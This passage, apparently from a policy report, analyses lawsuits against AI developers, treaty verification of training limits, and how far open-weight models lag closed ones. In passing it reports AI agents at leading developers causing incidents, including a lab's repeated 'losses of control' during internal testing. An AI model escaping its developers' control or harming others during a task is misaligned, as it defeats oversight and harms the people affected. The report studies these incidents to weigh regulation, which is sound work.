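Courts can act where no AI law applies, if someone can identify the defendant and show that it did harm. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, relying on two old, general rules. One forbids unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state argues that OpenAI broke it by misleading the public about its safeguards. The other lets the state stop a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares. Neither rule depends on whether OpenAI had put the model on sale, so the suit covers internal testing, which product laws tend to miss.

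The fines are small. The state asks for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If the judge counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court could count many more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement separately. More importantly, Bonta also wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

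The suit also shows how slow this route is. The attack was in July, Bonta announced an investigation in September, and the state sued in November. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. An auditor with a right of access would have had better evidence, and might have had it before the attack.

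Four nonprofits want a court to act before the worst harm occurs. On 12 November, they asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on the same law against unfair business practices. As evidence, they cite this year's incidents and the companies' own warnings, including the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

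California wants safer testing at one company, and a judge can compare the company's testing with what it promised. The nonprofits want five companies to halt, so a judge would have to decide what counts as a new model and how long the halt must last. Such an order would constrain American frontier developers more than any statute in force. It would not bind Zhipu, Moonshot or anyone who already has their weights, so open-weight models could catch up with those of the halted companies. Both suits are only weeks old, and a plaintiff may find it harder to persuade a court to prevent a future catastrophe than to compensate for a past break-in.

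### What treaty-grade verification would have to show

An agreement between states could cover foreign developers and perhaps some military work. Brundage and colleagues conceived AAL-4 partly for such agreements. They call its result "treaty-grade" because it must hold up even against a party determined to cheat. Auditors must also discover a violation before it can do significant harm.

The time available to detect a violation depends on its size. If a state secretly diverts 10,000 chips, it needs about 87 days to train a model using 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so monthly inspections would give the other side two or three chances to notice. With 50,000 chips, it needs about 17 days and could start and finish between two inspections. Countries with more chips therefore need more nearly continuous monitoring.

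What the states promise matters as much. In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-4 conclusion, the auditors confirm that a party has kept to limits on fine-tuning models for dangerous abilities. Fine-tuning takes very little computing power. The benefits office's training on old case files took 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, which a single chip could perform in about five days. That is one part in 70 million of a year's computing in a country with a million chips. Auditors could look for fine-tuning in the logs of a data centre they monitor, but a party that wanted to cheat would do it somewhere else. If the starting model has open weights, the party would not need to take anything from a monitored site.

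A treaty that limits large training runs is therefore much easier to verify than one that limits what people do with finished models. It would still need a complete list of large data centres, including military ones. Brundage and colleagues write that governments would probably have to take part in the audits, because private auditors lack the necessary legitimacy, enforcement powers and access to secrets. The audit teams might need members from several countries, with security clearances.

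No court has authority over the two states, so the only consequences of a proven violation are those the other state can impose, such as cutting off trade or resuming its own training. If catching up would take a year, an accurate report that arrives after six months may still come too late to deter anyone.

### Whether the gaps make tiered rules symbolic

These gaps support an argument that tiered rules are largely symbolic. The people most likely to misuse a model can download one, the armed forces are exempt, and a careless foreign developer may never appear before a local court. Meanwhile, hospitals and benefits offices, which pose no threat of attack, must do the paperwork to comply. On this view, a higher assurance level at a few American companies gives the public a lot of information about the models it is least worried about.

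The opposing argument is that dangerous abilities appear first in models the state can regulate, because only a few developers can build the most capable models and most of them don't publish the weights. On this view, rules for those developers cover most of the danger until open-weight models catch up. How useful the rules are depends on how long that takes.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. The lag is longer for cyberattacks alone. Barry measured that lag for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a range for it.

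| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | General ability, citing Epoch AI's average | About 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
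| Barry | Cyberattacks | 6–7 months |

The House chairmen write that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite GLM-5.3, which Anthropic found comparable to its own Claude Mythos Preview from five months earlier. The measurements put the gap at around six months, so the chairmen are more convincing that the lag is no longer safe than that it is no longer six months. AISI found that the gap has broadly held since July, but that Kimi K3.1 Pro now matches Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks. Even with a constant lag, the danger can grow if both open and closed models keep improving.

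These figures also understate the closed developers' lead, because those developers may have had equally good models in private for some time before releasing them. That strengthens the case for rules on internal deployment, since the most capable models at any moment are probably available only to their developers.

A few months are valuable only if people do something with them. Imagine that a new hacking ability would allow ten serious attacks a month if everyone had it today, and that defenders with early access fix a share *s* of the remaining weaknesses each month. After a delay of *d* months, the rate is

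10 × (1 − *s*)ᵈ.

If defenders fix 20% of the remaining vulnerabilities each month, a three-month delay lowers the rate from 10 attacks a month to 5.1, and a six-month delay lowers it to 2.6. If they fix nothing, the attacks start later but at the same rate. These figures are invented, but there is some evidence that defenders can make use of a delay. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became widely available. No law required Anthropic to do this, and a competitor could have chosen differently. A rule for frontier developers could make such a restriction mandatory.

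The same delay would help much less against a biological weapon. Engineers can patch a server in days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to a whole population takes far longer. For such dangers, the argument for regulating only the frontier is weak unless governments also stop developers from publishing the weights.

Rules for frontier developers may also slow the developers behind them. If part of Chinese developers' progress comes from outputs collected through fraudulent accounts, better security at American companies would leave them further behind. The House chairmen believe much of the progress comes from this, but nobody has shown how large the share is. Some of it presumably comes from Moonshot's and Zhipu's own research, which no American audit would affect.

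This year's incidents support the second argument less than they appear to. Agents at the leading American developers caused the best-documented ones, but those companies keep records and search them, sometimes because a regulator or a victim asks. Nobody searches the logs of someone running DeepSeek's model at home. The attack on the South Korean banks was discovered because banks notice break-ins, and a less conspicuous use of the same model might never have been counted.
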